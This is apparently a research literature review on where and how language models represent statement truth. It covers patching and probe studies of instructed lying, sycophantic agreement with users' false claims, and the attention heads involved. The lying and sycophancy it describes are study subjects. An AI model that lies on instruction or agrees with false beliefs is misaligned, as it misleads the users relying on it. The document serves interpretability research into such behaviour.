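The reversal may have a more mundane explanation. In an honest run, a true statement always goes with the answer "True", so a probe trained there may learn to detect the planned answer instead of the statement's truth. In a lying run, a true statement goes with the answer "False", so a probe that tracks the answer gets nearly everything wrong. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the flipped representation could encode truth, the intention to lie, or the answer token.

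Most of attention's direct contribution to the score of the correct answer over the wrong one comes from layers 45 to 75, and almost none comes from layers below 40. So the 46 heads affect the answer indirectly, by changing something that later layers turn into "True" or "False". This is weak evidence against the idea that the reversed signal at layer 23 simply represents the answer word, because a model could represent the answer it will give well before it starts raising that word's score.

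The patch doesn't settle this either, because the honest donor run uses the same statement as the recipient, so it supplies both the instruction to be honest and the correct answer. A donor run with a different statement would separate the two. For example, one could patch heads from an honest run on a false statement into a lying run on a true one. Both runs answer "False" before the patch. The answer should change to "True" if the heads carry the instruction and stay "False" if they carry the planned answer.

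### Rotation of the factuality direction

Campbell and colleagues found with probes that the signal reverses somewhere in the middle of the model. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, follow the change from layer to layer. For the honest runs, they average the hidden states at one token position separately for true and false statements. The difference between the two averages is a truth direction, which they call a factuality direction. They do the same for the lying runs, then compare the two directions at each layer by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

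In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the two directions are nearly parallel in the early-middle layers, once true and false statements have separated. Their similarity starts to drop at about layer 9, and by the late layers they are nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues call this rotation. They measure it as the largest drop in similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half, so it ranges from 0 for no rotation to 2 for a complete reversal. It averaged 1.45 over 148 wordings of the instruction to lie.

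An earlier blog post, *iterative refinement stages of lying in llms*, reported the same rotation in Llama-2-7b-chat, at about layers 13 to 19. It also found that a small model, Qwen-1.8b-chat, neither rotated the direction nor lied when told to. According to the post, "rotation" may not be quite the right word, since the layers may instead project the lying states into a different subspace.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable. Just before the model answers, its hidden state for a true statement must lead to "True" in an honest run and "False" in a lying run. The two directions are therefore likely to oppose each other in the last layers of any model that lies in a single word, and there is no reason to expect this in a model that doesn't lie. It's more informative that the directions agree in the earlier layers and become opposed in the middle layers.

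Rotation isn't specific to lying, either. Yang and colleagues told the model that Alice and Bob sit facing each other at a table with a plant on Alice's left, then asked which side the plant is on for Alice or for Bob. The direction that separates "left" from "right" rotated by 1.40 between the two questions, about as much as when the model is told to lie. The evidence for sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's wrong opinion, is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Rotation averaged 1.16, but in the researchers' test, which shuffles the true and false labels, this was no larger than expected by chance (p = 0.63). Their measure takes the largest drop among many pairs of layers, so even meaningless directions can score high.

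#### Do the same heads drive rotation and lying?

Yang and colleagues patched heads in the opposite direction to Campbell's main experiment, putting each head's average output over lying runs into an honest run. They used 20 lying instructions with up to 100 examples each. They measured how much patching changed the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect answers, and how far it rotated the factuality direction compared with a real lying run.

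Most heads had little or no effect when patched alone. The heads with the largest effects were in layers 13 to 15. The researchers ranked the heads by their effect on the answer and patched the top one, the top two and so on up to 30. A few heads reproduced most of the effect on the answer, and rotation rose with it. Patching the same number of random heads barely changed either.

Other studies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct point to nearby layers. Huan and colleagues found a few important heads in layers 13 and 15. Long and colleagues, using statements about cities, found that the model's internal features shifted most under deceptive instructions at layers 10 to 15. These layers are between a third and half of the way up the model, while Campbell's layers 19 to 23 are only about a quarter of the way up LLaMA-2-70b-chat. Across 20 models, *Interpretability of LLM Deception* reports that the few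 heads responsible for lying are in the last of three stages of processing, and that how far a model gets through this stage predicts whether it can lie.

Patching in the average output also helps with the question that Campbell's patch left open. An average over many true and false statements can carry the instruction to lie but hardly the verdict on one particular statement, so if the patch makes an honest model lie, the heads must pass on something like the instruction. But the patch also erases whatever each head contributed about the statement at hand, and that alone could shrink the gap between the two answers. The matching rise in rotation is some evidence against this explanation, because lost information should blur the factuality direction more than rotate it.

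The experiment doesn't show that rotating the factuality direction causes the lie. The patched heads may change the direction and the answer separately, and Yang and colleagues claim only that the two changes seem to have a common cause. To test whether the rotation causes the lie, a researcher would have to rotate the factuality direction without changing the rest of the hidden state, then check whether the answer changes.

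They also ran the head experiment only for lying, so it doesn't show whether the same heads turn "left" into "right" for Bob. There is some evidence that lying and sycophancy share heads. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found that the top heads for instructed lying overlap with those for sycophancy in all seven models tested for overlap.

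## Do the same attention heads respond to falsehood across models and tasks?

When a user claims that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model agrees, the model may have failed to detect the error, or it may have detected the error and agreed anyway. Pandey tried to tell these two cases apart in a single-author preprint on twelve open models from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. If a model detects the error, the attention heads that respond to a false statement should also respond to a user's false belief.

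The experiment used two kinds of prompt. One asked whether a statement was true or false. In the other, a user answered a trivia question and asked "Am I correct?". Both included correct and incorrect claims. The two tasks used different trivia questions, so a head that responds to one particular topic would not show up in both.

### Ranking heads by what they write

Patching every head separately is expensive in a large model. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, and Pandey puts the cost at more than 50 GPU-hours for each model of 32 billion parameters or more. The main ranking therefore uses a cheaper measure, the size of the difference that a head writes at the last token of the prompt:

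$$\text{score}(h) = \lVert \bar{o}_h^{\,\text{false}} - \bar{o}_h^{\,\text{true}} \rVert$$

Here $\bar{o}_h$ is the vector that head *h* adds to the residual stream, averaged over either the prompts with false claims or those with true claims. One set of ordinary runs is enough to score every head.

The measure can stand in for patching because patching a head changes its output by this difference. Patching a head that writes the same vector in both runs can't change the answer. But a large difference may also have no effect if later layers don't use it. Attribution patching accounts for this with the gradient, which Pandey's score leaves out.

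Pandey compared the ranking with actual patching of single heads in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.41 to 0.61, so the score explains between a sixth and just over a third of the variation in patching effects. Among the 15 heads with the largest patching effects on each task, the two tasks shared 10 in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but the ranking had found 21 of 32 heads shared in that model. No single-head patching results exist for the larger models, where the ranking matters most.

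*COMPASS* (2026), a method for steering models towards correct answers, starts from a similar observation. A probe can read from several heads whether an answer is correct, but only a few of those heads change the answer when researchers intervene on them.

The ranking also scores heads only at the last token. A head that moves information from "Toronto" to the full stop but writes nothing at the last token gets a score of zero. The method can therefore find heads that deliver a truth signal to the last token, where the model answers, but not heads that first gather that signal at the end of the statement.

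### How far the rankings overlap

For a model with *N* heads, Pandey compared the top √*N* heads (rounded up) on each task. Two random sets of that size would share about one head on average, whatever the size of the model, but the actual overlap was far larger.

| Model | Heads | Top heads compared | Shared by both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 (75%) |
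| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 (67%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 (79%) |

Across all twelve models, the shared portion ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

Any two tasks would share some heads, because certain heads are active in most tasks. Pandey estimated this baseline with sentiment and topic tasks, which gave 4 to 7 times the overlap expected by chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks about correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, a question-answering task shared 13 of 15 heads when it involved judging correctness and 5 when it did not. Pandey also shuffled the heads within each layer, to test whether the overlap arose only because important heads cluster in the same layers. In eight models, 10,000 shuffles almost never produced as much overlap as was observed. The ranking of heads also barely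 changed with a second trivia dataset, correlating at about 0.99 with the first in the two models tested.

Two tasks can use the same heads in different ways, so Pandey used path patching to compare the connections between heads and from heads to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections correlated at 0.993 between judging statements and responding to a user's belief. Over the 216 connections that also appeared in instructed lying, the correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, the correlations ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. Phi-4 has the smallest overlap in the table, but its 16 shared heads restored 90% to 102% of the gap between the two runs on all three tasks, while other heads restored almost nothing.

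A few very strong connections can bring a correlation close to 1 even if the many weak ones differ, so these correlations suggest only that the strongest connections are the same. For the largest models, Pandey could test only the direct effect of heads on the output.

### Detecting a false claim or giving in to it

Both of Pandey's main rankings of attention heads compare a wrong claim with a right one. In the second task, a user states the claim in both conditions, and the score does not depend on whether the model agrees. Much of the overlap between the rankings may therefore come from measuring the same thing in two wordings. The overlap supports the idea that models register the error, but it doesn't identify the heads that make them agree with the user.

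Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, make this criticism and use a different contrast. They took questions that a model answered correctly until a user named a wrong answer, then patched from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the last token's hidden state began to restore the right answer around layer 12. In a control that contained no opinion and only swapped the letters of two answer options, patching had no effect until layer 17. So the information about the user's opinion arrives several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

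A small set of early heads moved it there. When Chen and colleagues ablated these heads, the model mostly stopped giving in to the user's opinion, while its accuracy on questions without an opinion barely fell. Silencing Pandey's shared heads in Gemma-2-2B instead raised agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%. These results make sense if Chen's heads pass on "the user says B" and Pandey's pass on "this claim is wrong". Neither study tested the other's heads, though, so the two sets may overlap.

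Researchers who compare runs where the model gives in with runs where it holds firm find much less overlap with truth:

- Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, challenged Gemma-3-4B after correct answers with phrases like "are you sure?". Only about a third of the 32 heads that best predicted a retraction were also among the top 32 for truthfulness. Steering along the truthful direction made answers more accurate but did not reduce retractions.
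- Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements and tested them on cases where a model changed its answer to suit the user. The probes scored only 0.59 and 0.62 in two Llama chat models, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.74 in the versions before chat training.

Pandey attributes Genadi's result to differences in prompt format and claims to avoid them by using identical templates for both tasks. But the preprint lists different templates for the two tasks, and elsewhere Pandey cites their differences as evidence that the overlap doesn't depend on wording. It seems more likely that the studies disagree because they measured different things.

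### Silencing the heads does not stop the model judging statements

If a model relied on the shared heads to tell true statements from false ones, removing them should lower its accuracy. Pandey set the heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on factual statements. Accuracy went from 69% to 70% in Gemma-2-2B and from 68.5% to 67.5% in Qwen2.5-32B. The heads carry a signal that differs between true and false statements, but the models can label those statements about as accurately without these heads.

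Accuracy in Qwen3-8B also stayed the same, at 50%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so this model had no accuracy to lose, and its result is almost uninformative. Even Gemma's 69% is only 19 points above guessing. Accuracy also changes only when an answer flips, so it would miss a drop in the model's preference for the right label that was too small to change the answer. The log-probability difference would show that drop.

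The model may reach its judgement before these heads read it. Pandey found that the top shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attend to punctuation, formatting tokens and template words such as "Am" and "correct". They attend to nearly the same positions whether the claim is right or wrong, so the difference must lie in what they copy. This fits the finding that information about a statement collects on its closing punctuation. Other heads could read the same tokens, which would explain why the model can do without this set. However, attention patterns are only suggestive, and no experiment has patched those tokens to see whether the heads' signal changes.

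Another possibility is that the heads affect only the response to a user. If so, Gemma's rise in agreement from 28% to 81% shows that the heads help it resist a false belief. But in Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points, so the same procedure finds heads that reduce agreement in one model and increase it in another. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference. Both results are compatible with that conclusion, but not with a truth signal that always works against agreement.

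### Why removal fails at 70 billion parameters

In larger models, patching the shared heads still works, but removing them doesn't have the expected effect on sycophancy. The next table compares the two methods. The patching numbers show how much of the gap between the two runs the heads closed. Removal replaces each head's output with its average, and a positive number there means the heads were needed.

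| Model | Patching shared heads | Patching random heads | Removing shared heads | Removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Pandey attributes the pattern to redundancy, in which several components carry the same signal (the OR case from the first section). If a hundred heads carry the signal that a claim is false and a researcher removes 57, the remaining 43 can still influence the output. Patching the 57 with the opposite signal moves the output part of the way, even though the other heads haven't changed. Backup heads can have the same effect.

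The best evidence for redundancy comes from a third intervention, in which Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the residual stream. This erases the signal whichever component wrote it. Agreement with false beliefs rose by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Removing the shared heads raised it by only 3.5 and 3 points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of removing random heads. So the signal affects agreement in these models, but much of it seems to come from components other than the shared heads.

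There are other explanations for part of this. The shared heads make up 6% of all heads in Gemma-2-2B but only 1% in the Llama models, because the ranking's cut-off grows more slowly than the number of heads. A fairer test would remove a larger share of the heads, or add heads one by one, as Huan and colleagues did for lying. Redundancy would explain a small effect from removal, but not the −20.1% in Llama-3.3-70B, which is much larger than the effect of removing random heads. Pandey suggests that agreement in that model was too rare, at 3.5%, to move much, but the intervention was expected to raise agreement, and removing the direction raised it by 27 points from the same starting point.

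Redundancy also occurs in smaller models. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used system prompts to make a Gemma-2 model flatter users, agree warmly or avoid conflict. Adding a few directions to neutral runs reproduced 98% of the shift towards flattery, 86% for warm agreement and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from the prompted runs changed the output by less than 7%. The directions were removed at only one layer and the last token, so later heads could have restored the information from earlier tokens.

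Because of redundancy, a head may contribute to a judgement even if ablating it has no effect, and a successful patch doesn't show that the patched head is the only one involved. There may be no single list of heads responsible for a judgement, and the 46 heads for lying in LLaMA-2-70b-chat may likewise be only one of several possible sets.

### Opinions use the same heads in another direction

Pandey ranked heads on prompts where a model agreed or disagreed with claims that have no right answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza," and compared this ranking with the other two. In five models, the number of heads near the top of all three lists was 51 to 1,755 times what chance would predict. These ratios are large because three random lists would almost never share a head. In Gemma-2-2B, the ratio of 51 corresponds to four shared heads.

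However, what the heads wrote depended on the task. The opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with a cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.14 in every model tested. When each of the top 20 heads' outputs was compared between the two factual tasks, the average similarity was 0.43 to 0.81 across six models. Zeroing the heads shared by all three tasks had small effects on opinions, in opposite directions for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

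This weakens any argument that relies on the positions of heads alone. The ranking measures how much a head writes and ignores the direction, so a head that signals falsehood can rank as high as one that signals disagreement about pizza. Even between the two factual tasks, at least one of the top 20 heads wrote in somewhat opposite directions in five of the six models. The evidence is stronger for a shared signal across the group of heads than for any one "falsehood head".

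### The heads differ from model to model

Pandey finds that the two tasks share heads within each of the twelve models, but the shared heads differ between Gemma and Llama. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 6 of a layer to do the same thing in separately trained models.

Related models are more alike in which heads carry information about truthfulness. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) scored every attention head by how well a probe on its output could tell whether an answer was faithful to a supplied text or image. The scores of Vicuna-7B and two image-reading models built from it correlated at about 0.51 to 0.64, even when the datasets differed between parent and descendant, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B. The scores probably carried over because further training hardly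 changed the attention heads' weights.

It may also explain why the heads survive training against sycophancy. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and it agreed with false beliefs 3.5% of the time instead of 39%. Pandey found that the two tasks shared 51 of their top 72 heads in Llama-3.3, compared with 57 in Llama-3.1. The training changed how the model used the signal much more than it changed which heads carried it.

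### Heads that turn "true" into "false"

*From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms* (Saraipour and Zhang, 2025), a small study of logic puzzles, shows in more detail how a head's role can depend on the task. It tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is". The prompt already contains the word "true", so the model only has to find and repeat it, which takes no knowledge of the world. GPT-2 small can't reliably answer questions like "True or False? Dogs have four legs", so the heads in this study handle the words "true" and "false", and the experiment doesn't show how a model decides whether a claim is true.

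Saraipour and Zhang used path patching to find a few heads in later layers that attend to the truth value and copy it to the last position. A circuit containing only these "truth heads" had a score difference of 1.93 in favor of the right answer, compared with 1.86 for the whole model.

In a second version, the prompt says that the two statements are opposites, so if A is true, the model should answer "false", a word that does not appear in the prompt. The important heads also attend to "true", but they lower its score instead of raising it. Saraipour and Zhang call them negative truth heads. Feed-forward layers then raise the scores of both "true" and "false", which leaves "false" ahead. Together, these heads and feed-forward layers recovered about 85% of the model's performance.

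Replacing the output of one of them, head 7 in layer 10, with an average made the model better at repeating "true" on the first task, but removing the head made the model much worse on the second. Earlier work on GPT-2 small described this head as lowering the scores of words it attends to, including names, so its role may not be specific to truth.

The model was also much better at turning "true" into "false" than the reverse. When A was false in the prompt, it often answered "false" for B as well. A general mechanism for negation should work in both directions, so these heads may do something narrower, such as suppressing a word that has just appeared, and a bias towards "false" may explain the rest of the model's behaviour.

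## How do the patterns change with model size, model family and kind of statement?

Most of the evidence that truth is stored at the end of a statement comes from one model, LLaMA-2-13B, and one statement about Chicago. In an appendix, Marks and Tegmark repeated the patching experiment on the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, using a statement about a Spanish translation as well as one about a city.

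### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

The appendix contains six grids, one for each pairing of a model with a kind of statement. In the 7B and 13B models, information gathers at the full stop for both kinds of statement, but in the 70B model it does so only for statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark call the 70B model's behaviour context-dependent.

These grids cover only two of the paper's datasets and leave out negated statements, number comparisons, and statements that join two claims. The contrast in the 70B model is also based on only one city and one Spanish word.

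In the 70B model, a probe can detect whether a translation is true from the hidden states at the end of the statement, even though patching the full stop there has little effect. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy in both the 13B and the 70B model, and probes generally transferred better between topics in larger models.

### Shifting the verdict along a truth direction

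A later experiment in the same paper makes the 70B result harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the group (b) hidden states of false translations and subtracted it from those of true ones, instead of copying states from a donor. The prompt contained two labelled translations and a third for the model to label. They averaged the results over their translation dataset.

They took each direction from a probe and scaled it so that adding it to the average false statement gave it the same probe score as the average true statement. The normalized effect is calculated as before, except that the average over true statements replaces the donor run.

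The table shows some of the results. A mass-mean direction is the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements. Logistic regression is a standard way to train a classifier.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
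| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Comparisons ("larger" and "smaller"), mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can reverse most verdicts on Spanish translations in both models. The choice of direction matters a lot in the 13B model, where the effect from true to false ranged from 0.13 to 0.97 across all the directions that came from true and false statements. In the 70B model, this effect was between 0.89 and 1.03 for all of these directions, and the effect from false to true was always smaller, at 0.54 to 0.81.

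Measuring the effects in probabilities may explain part of this lopsided result, but the 70B model may also tend to answer FALSE when its hidden states are disturbed. Adding a random direction would test this, but the experiment doesn't include one. The direction computed from likely and unlikely text is a partial control. It moved true statements only 0.27 of the way to FALSE, but it moved false statements 0.68 of the way to TRUE, more than some truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the translation dataset (r = 0.95), though they list the strength of the effect as an open question.

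### Why the shift works where patching didn't

The 70B model changes its verdict on translations when the researchers shift each of its group (b) states, but patching found no summary of a translation on the full stop. The paper doesn't specify which layers group (b) covers in the 70B model, or whether the group comes from the grid for cities or the grid for translations. The readme for *geometry of truth*, the code Marks and Tegmark released with the paper, points to the script for this experiment but doesn't list the layers either.

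The two results can still be compatible. For statements about cities, later layers of the 70B model use information at the full stop. They may read from that position for translations too, but the model may not have written a verdict there. The shift would then supply a verdict that the later layers can use. In that case, the shift shows that the model responds to a truth signal at that position, not that it normally puts one there.

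The shift is also a stronger intervention than the patch because it changes the whole group of hidden states in one run, while patching replaces one at a time. Shifts at successive layers also add up in the residual stream. In the first version of the paper, group (b) covered seven layers of LLaMA-2-13B. Adding the direction after each of them would leave up to seven copies in the stream, although one should be enough to turn an average false statement into an average true one.

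In the 13B model, group (b) also included the last word. If the 70B model stores its judgment of a translation at the last word, shifting the state there could change the answer even if the full stop plays no part. Redundancy, which Pandey found in newer 70B models, could also make the effect of patching any single position look small.

Shifting the last word and the full stop separately, one layer at a time, would help distinguish these explanations. This experiment would also need a random direction of the same length as a control, and patching results averaged over many translations instead of one.

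### Negations, counting and sums

The kind of statement also affects the layer at which a probe can read truth, and what it reads there. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark compared statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with their negations. At layer 6, the axes separating true from false pointed in opposite directions for the two kinds. By layer 11 they were roughly at right angles, and by layer 15 they were aligned.

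Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like a close association between the city and the country. This correlates with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in statements like "Paris is not in France". Group (b) started at layer 8 in the first version of the paper, so its lower layers may represent this association more than truth. Patching a city statement can't distinguish the two, because Toronto is both located in Canada and associated with it.

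Poulis and colleagues found the same reversal in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They trained probes at every layer and measured the chance that a probe scores a true statement higher than a false one. Probes trained on simple city statements were nearly perfect on those statements from layer 4. When the same probes were tested on negated statements, that chance was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

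Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation came from a direction that reverses under negation, and how much from a general direction that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general one for about 0.1. At layer 12 they were equal, at about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had earlier looked only at layer 12 and concluded that truth takes up two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues argue that this two-dimensional structure is a transition partway through the model instead of a fixed property.

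Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable much later in the model for statements that require counting or arithmetic than for simple facts. They used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and sums with one, two or three operations. For the harder ones, truth never became very clear. Their probe scored about 0.82 when the model had to count over five cities, and most of the drop from a nearly perfect score came when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting.

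Longer lists also make statements longer, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length explains part of the effect. Still, a layer chosen with a prompt about Toronto is probably too early for a statement like "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". If models also use truth in later layers for the kinds of statement where probes detect it later, a patching grid for sums would show the end-of-statement group in higher layers. The study used only probes, so this remains a prediction.

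### Asking for a verdict

Marks and Tegmark always put the request for a verdict after the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared a plain statement with a prompt that began "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". In the early and middle layers, their probes found very different directions under the two prompts, almost at right angles for simple facts. Prompts that asked for an assessment in different words gave directions similar to one another.

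The probes always read the last token, which was a full stop in the plain statement and a colon in the other prompt. To check whether the punctuation caused the difference between the directions, the researchers replaced the colon with a full stop, so that the prompt ended in "Answer." The direction hardly changed and was still just as far from the one for the plain statement.

Another control is more informative for the patching results. When they kept the question at the start but removed "Answer:", so the prompt ended with the statement's own full stop, the direction was closely aligned with the one for the plain statement. They conclude that the question alone doesn't produce the change. Much of the change probably comes from reading a different position. With "Answer:" at the end, the probe reads a token where the model is about to reply, as in group (c), rather than the end of the statement,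 as in group (b).

This also bears on whether information collects at the full stop only because the model expects to be asked for a verdict. Putting the question before the statement barely changed the probe direction at the full stop, so the model seems to represent truth there in much the same way whether or not it has been asked. However, finding two similar probe directions doesn't show that the model uses either of them.

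The word "Answer:" explains at most part of the shift in direction. When Poulis and colleagues opened the prompt with "Green table running bright." and kept "Answer:" at the end, the direction moved away from the plain one, but less than it did with a real question. Asking for a verdict also helped probes to transfer. Probes trained on sums with two operations did poorly on simple facts, negations and joined claims without a question, but averaged 0.96 with one. This improvement appeared in the Llama models, while in the Gemma models the gain was clearer for probes trained on counting. Poulis and colleagues tested only four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

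### Neurons in the middle layers

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared six models by looking for individual neurons that favour correct answers. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families and had 3 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order.

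The researchers scored each neuron with integrated gradients, a relative of attribution patching that averages the slope over 20 steps as the neuron's value moves from a baseline to its actual value. They counted a neuron as a truth neuron if it consistently raised the probability of the correct answer more than that of the wrong one across questions. They selected the neurons on one half of the data and ran the statistical test on the other.

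In all six models, most of these neurons were in the middle layers, with a smaller group in later ones. Li and colleagues say that this matches earlier findings on truth, including those of Marks and Tegmark. The match is loose, since it compares layers and not token positions. The later group may help to produce the answer instead of judging the statement, but their experiment doesn't test this.

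Setting the neurons to zero lowered accuracy in every model, while setting equal numbers of random neurons to zero hardly changed it. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 43% after losing 37 neurons. OLMo-2-7B fell only from 51% to 49% after losing 655, because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. The number of neurons is weak evidence about the models themselves, because Li and colleagues tuned the selection threshold separately for each one.

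### Rhymes and line breaks in fourteen models

No study has compared the patching grids for true and false statements across many model families. The closest comparison, in *Where's the Plan?*, concerns rhyme and covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The first line of the recipient prompt ended in a word such as "fright", and that of the donor prompt in one such as "fear". The paper measured how often completions rhymed with the donor's word.

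In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30 of 62. At the same point, patching the line break started to work, and its effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. The uncertainty is large (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect.

The result is the same when the patch covers every layer at once. Patching the line break then redirected 67% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, 0% in the 4B and 12B versions, 2% in Llama-3.1-70B and 1% in Qwen3-32B. Tokenization alone doesn't explain the difference. Gemma splits the comma and the line break into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one, but the smaller Gemma models also split them and still use the last word to determine the rhyme.

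In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe predicted the rhyme much better from the line break than from the next token, even though patching the line break had no effect. LLaMA-2-70B had a similar mismatch between probing and patching on translations.

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, so a search over single heads would have missed the mechanism. Patching the top three together also had no measurable effect, but patching all five redirected 46% of completions. Path patching from the last word through these heads redirected 57%.

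Size alone doesn't predict whether a model stores information on punctuation or line breaks. In LLaMA-2, the largest model stored information on the full stop less consistently than the smaller ones. In Gemma-3, only the largest model stored it on the line break, which fits the weak dependence on full stops in the small Gemma model that Chauhan and colleagues tested. Gemma-3-27B also stores confidence on a line break, so it may use line breaks to store information more generally.

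### Which models the evidence covers

The table sets the results for statements beside the closest results for other kinds of text.

| Study | Model | Kind of text | Position and layers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-7B and 13B | Cities and translations | Full stop, up to about layer 15 of 40 in 13B | Patching |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-70B | Cities | Full stop | Patching |
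| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-70B | Translations | No summary on the full stop | Patching |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B and 70B | Translations | Group (b), with no layers given for 70B | Shift along a truth direction |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Cities | Full stop, from layer 4, but reversed under negation until the middle layers | Probing |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Counting and sums | Last token, later layers | Probing |
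| Li and colleagues | Six models, 3B to 13B | Questions with two answers | Mostly middle layers, some later | Gradients and ablation |
| Thavarasa and Sukumar | Gemma-3-4B | Conditions stated in the prompt | Last token, layers 20 to 22 | Patching |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | Confidence in an answer | Line break, layers 25 and 26 | Patching |
| *Where's the Plan?* | Gemma-3-27B | Rhymes | Line break, peak at layer 33 of 62 | Patching |
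| *Where's the Plan?* | Smaller Gemma-3, all Qwen3 and Llama-3 | Rhymes | Last word of the line, weakly in the smallest models | Patching |

For statements about the world, patching grids that cover both positions and layers exist only for the LLaMA models from 2023. Pandey patched attention heads in newer families, but only at the last token of the prompt. No such grid exists for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, or for models that reason at length before answering. Outsiders can't run the experiment on the leading proprietary models, because patching requires access to a model's internal values.

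## Does a successful patch show that the model computes truth at that point?

When a patch changes the model's answer from FALSE to TRUE, the copied hidden state contains information that affects later layers. The patch doesn't show that this information is the statement's truth value, or that the model computed it at the patched position. Marks and Tegmark only hypothesized that the group (b) states, at the end of the statement, represent its truth.

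### What else a patched state carries

The full stops after "Toronto is in Canada" and "Chicago is in Canada" can differ in anything the model has registered about the two cities. At least four readings of that difference predict a successful patch:

| Reading | What the full stop holds in the Toronto run | How the patch leads to TRUE |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The statement is true | Later layers turn the verdict into a label |
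| Association | The city and the country go together closely | Later layers answer TRUE if the association is strong and there is no "not" |
| City | Toronto, or the country it is in | Later layers compare it with "Canada" |
| Prepared answer | The label TRUE | Later layers copy the label |

Likelihood is closely related to association, because familiar pairings make a sentence more likely. On the city statements, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it.

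*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) copied activations from invalid answers into GPT-oss-20B, layer by layer, while the model evaluated solutions. Patching early layers often flipped the verdict, since replacing an early activation is much like replacing the token itself. Patches also flipped it fairly often at layers where a probe could read whether the reasoning was valid, which the paper takes as evidence that the model uses that information. But the patch replaced the whole activation and the probe read only part of it, so the flips may have come from parts the probe didn't read.

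*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) trained a probe on Minerva-7B that told true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. In 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the true answer, removing the probe's direction never brought it back, while removing the direction for the false word did so in 11. This probe read a signal that the model's answers didn't depend on, though a more accurate one might have found a direction that affected them more.

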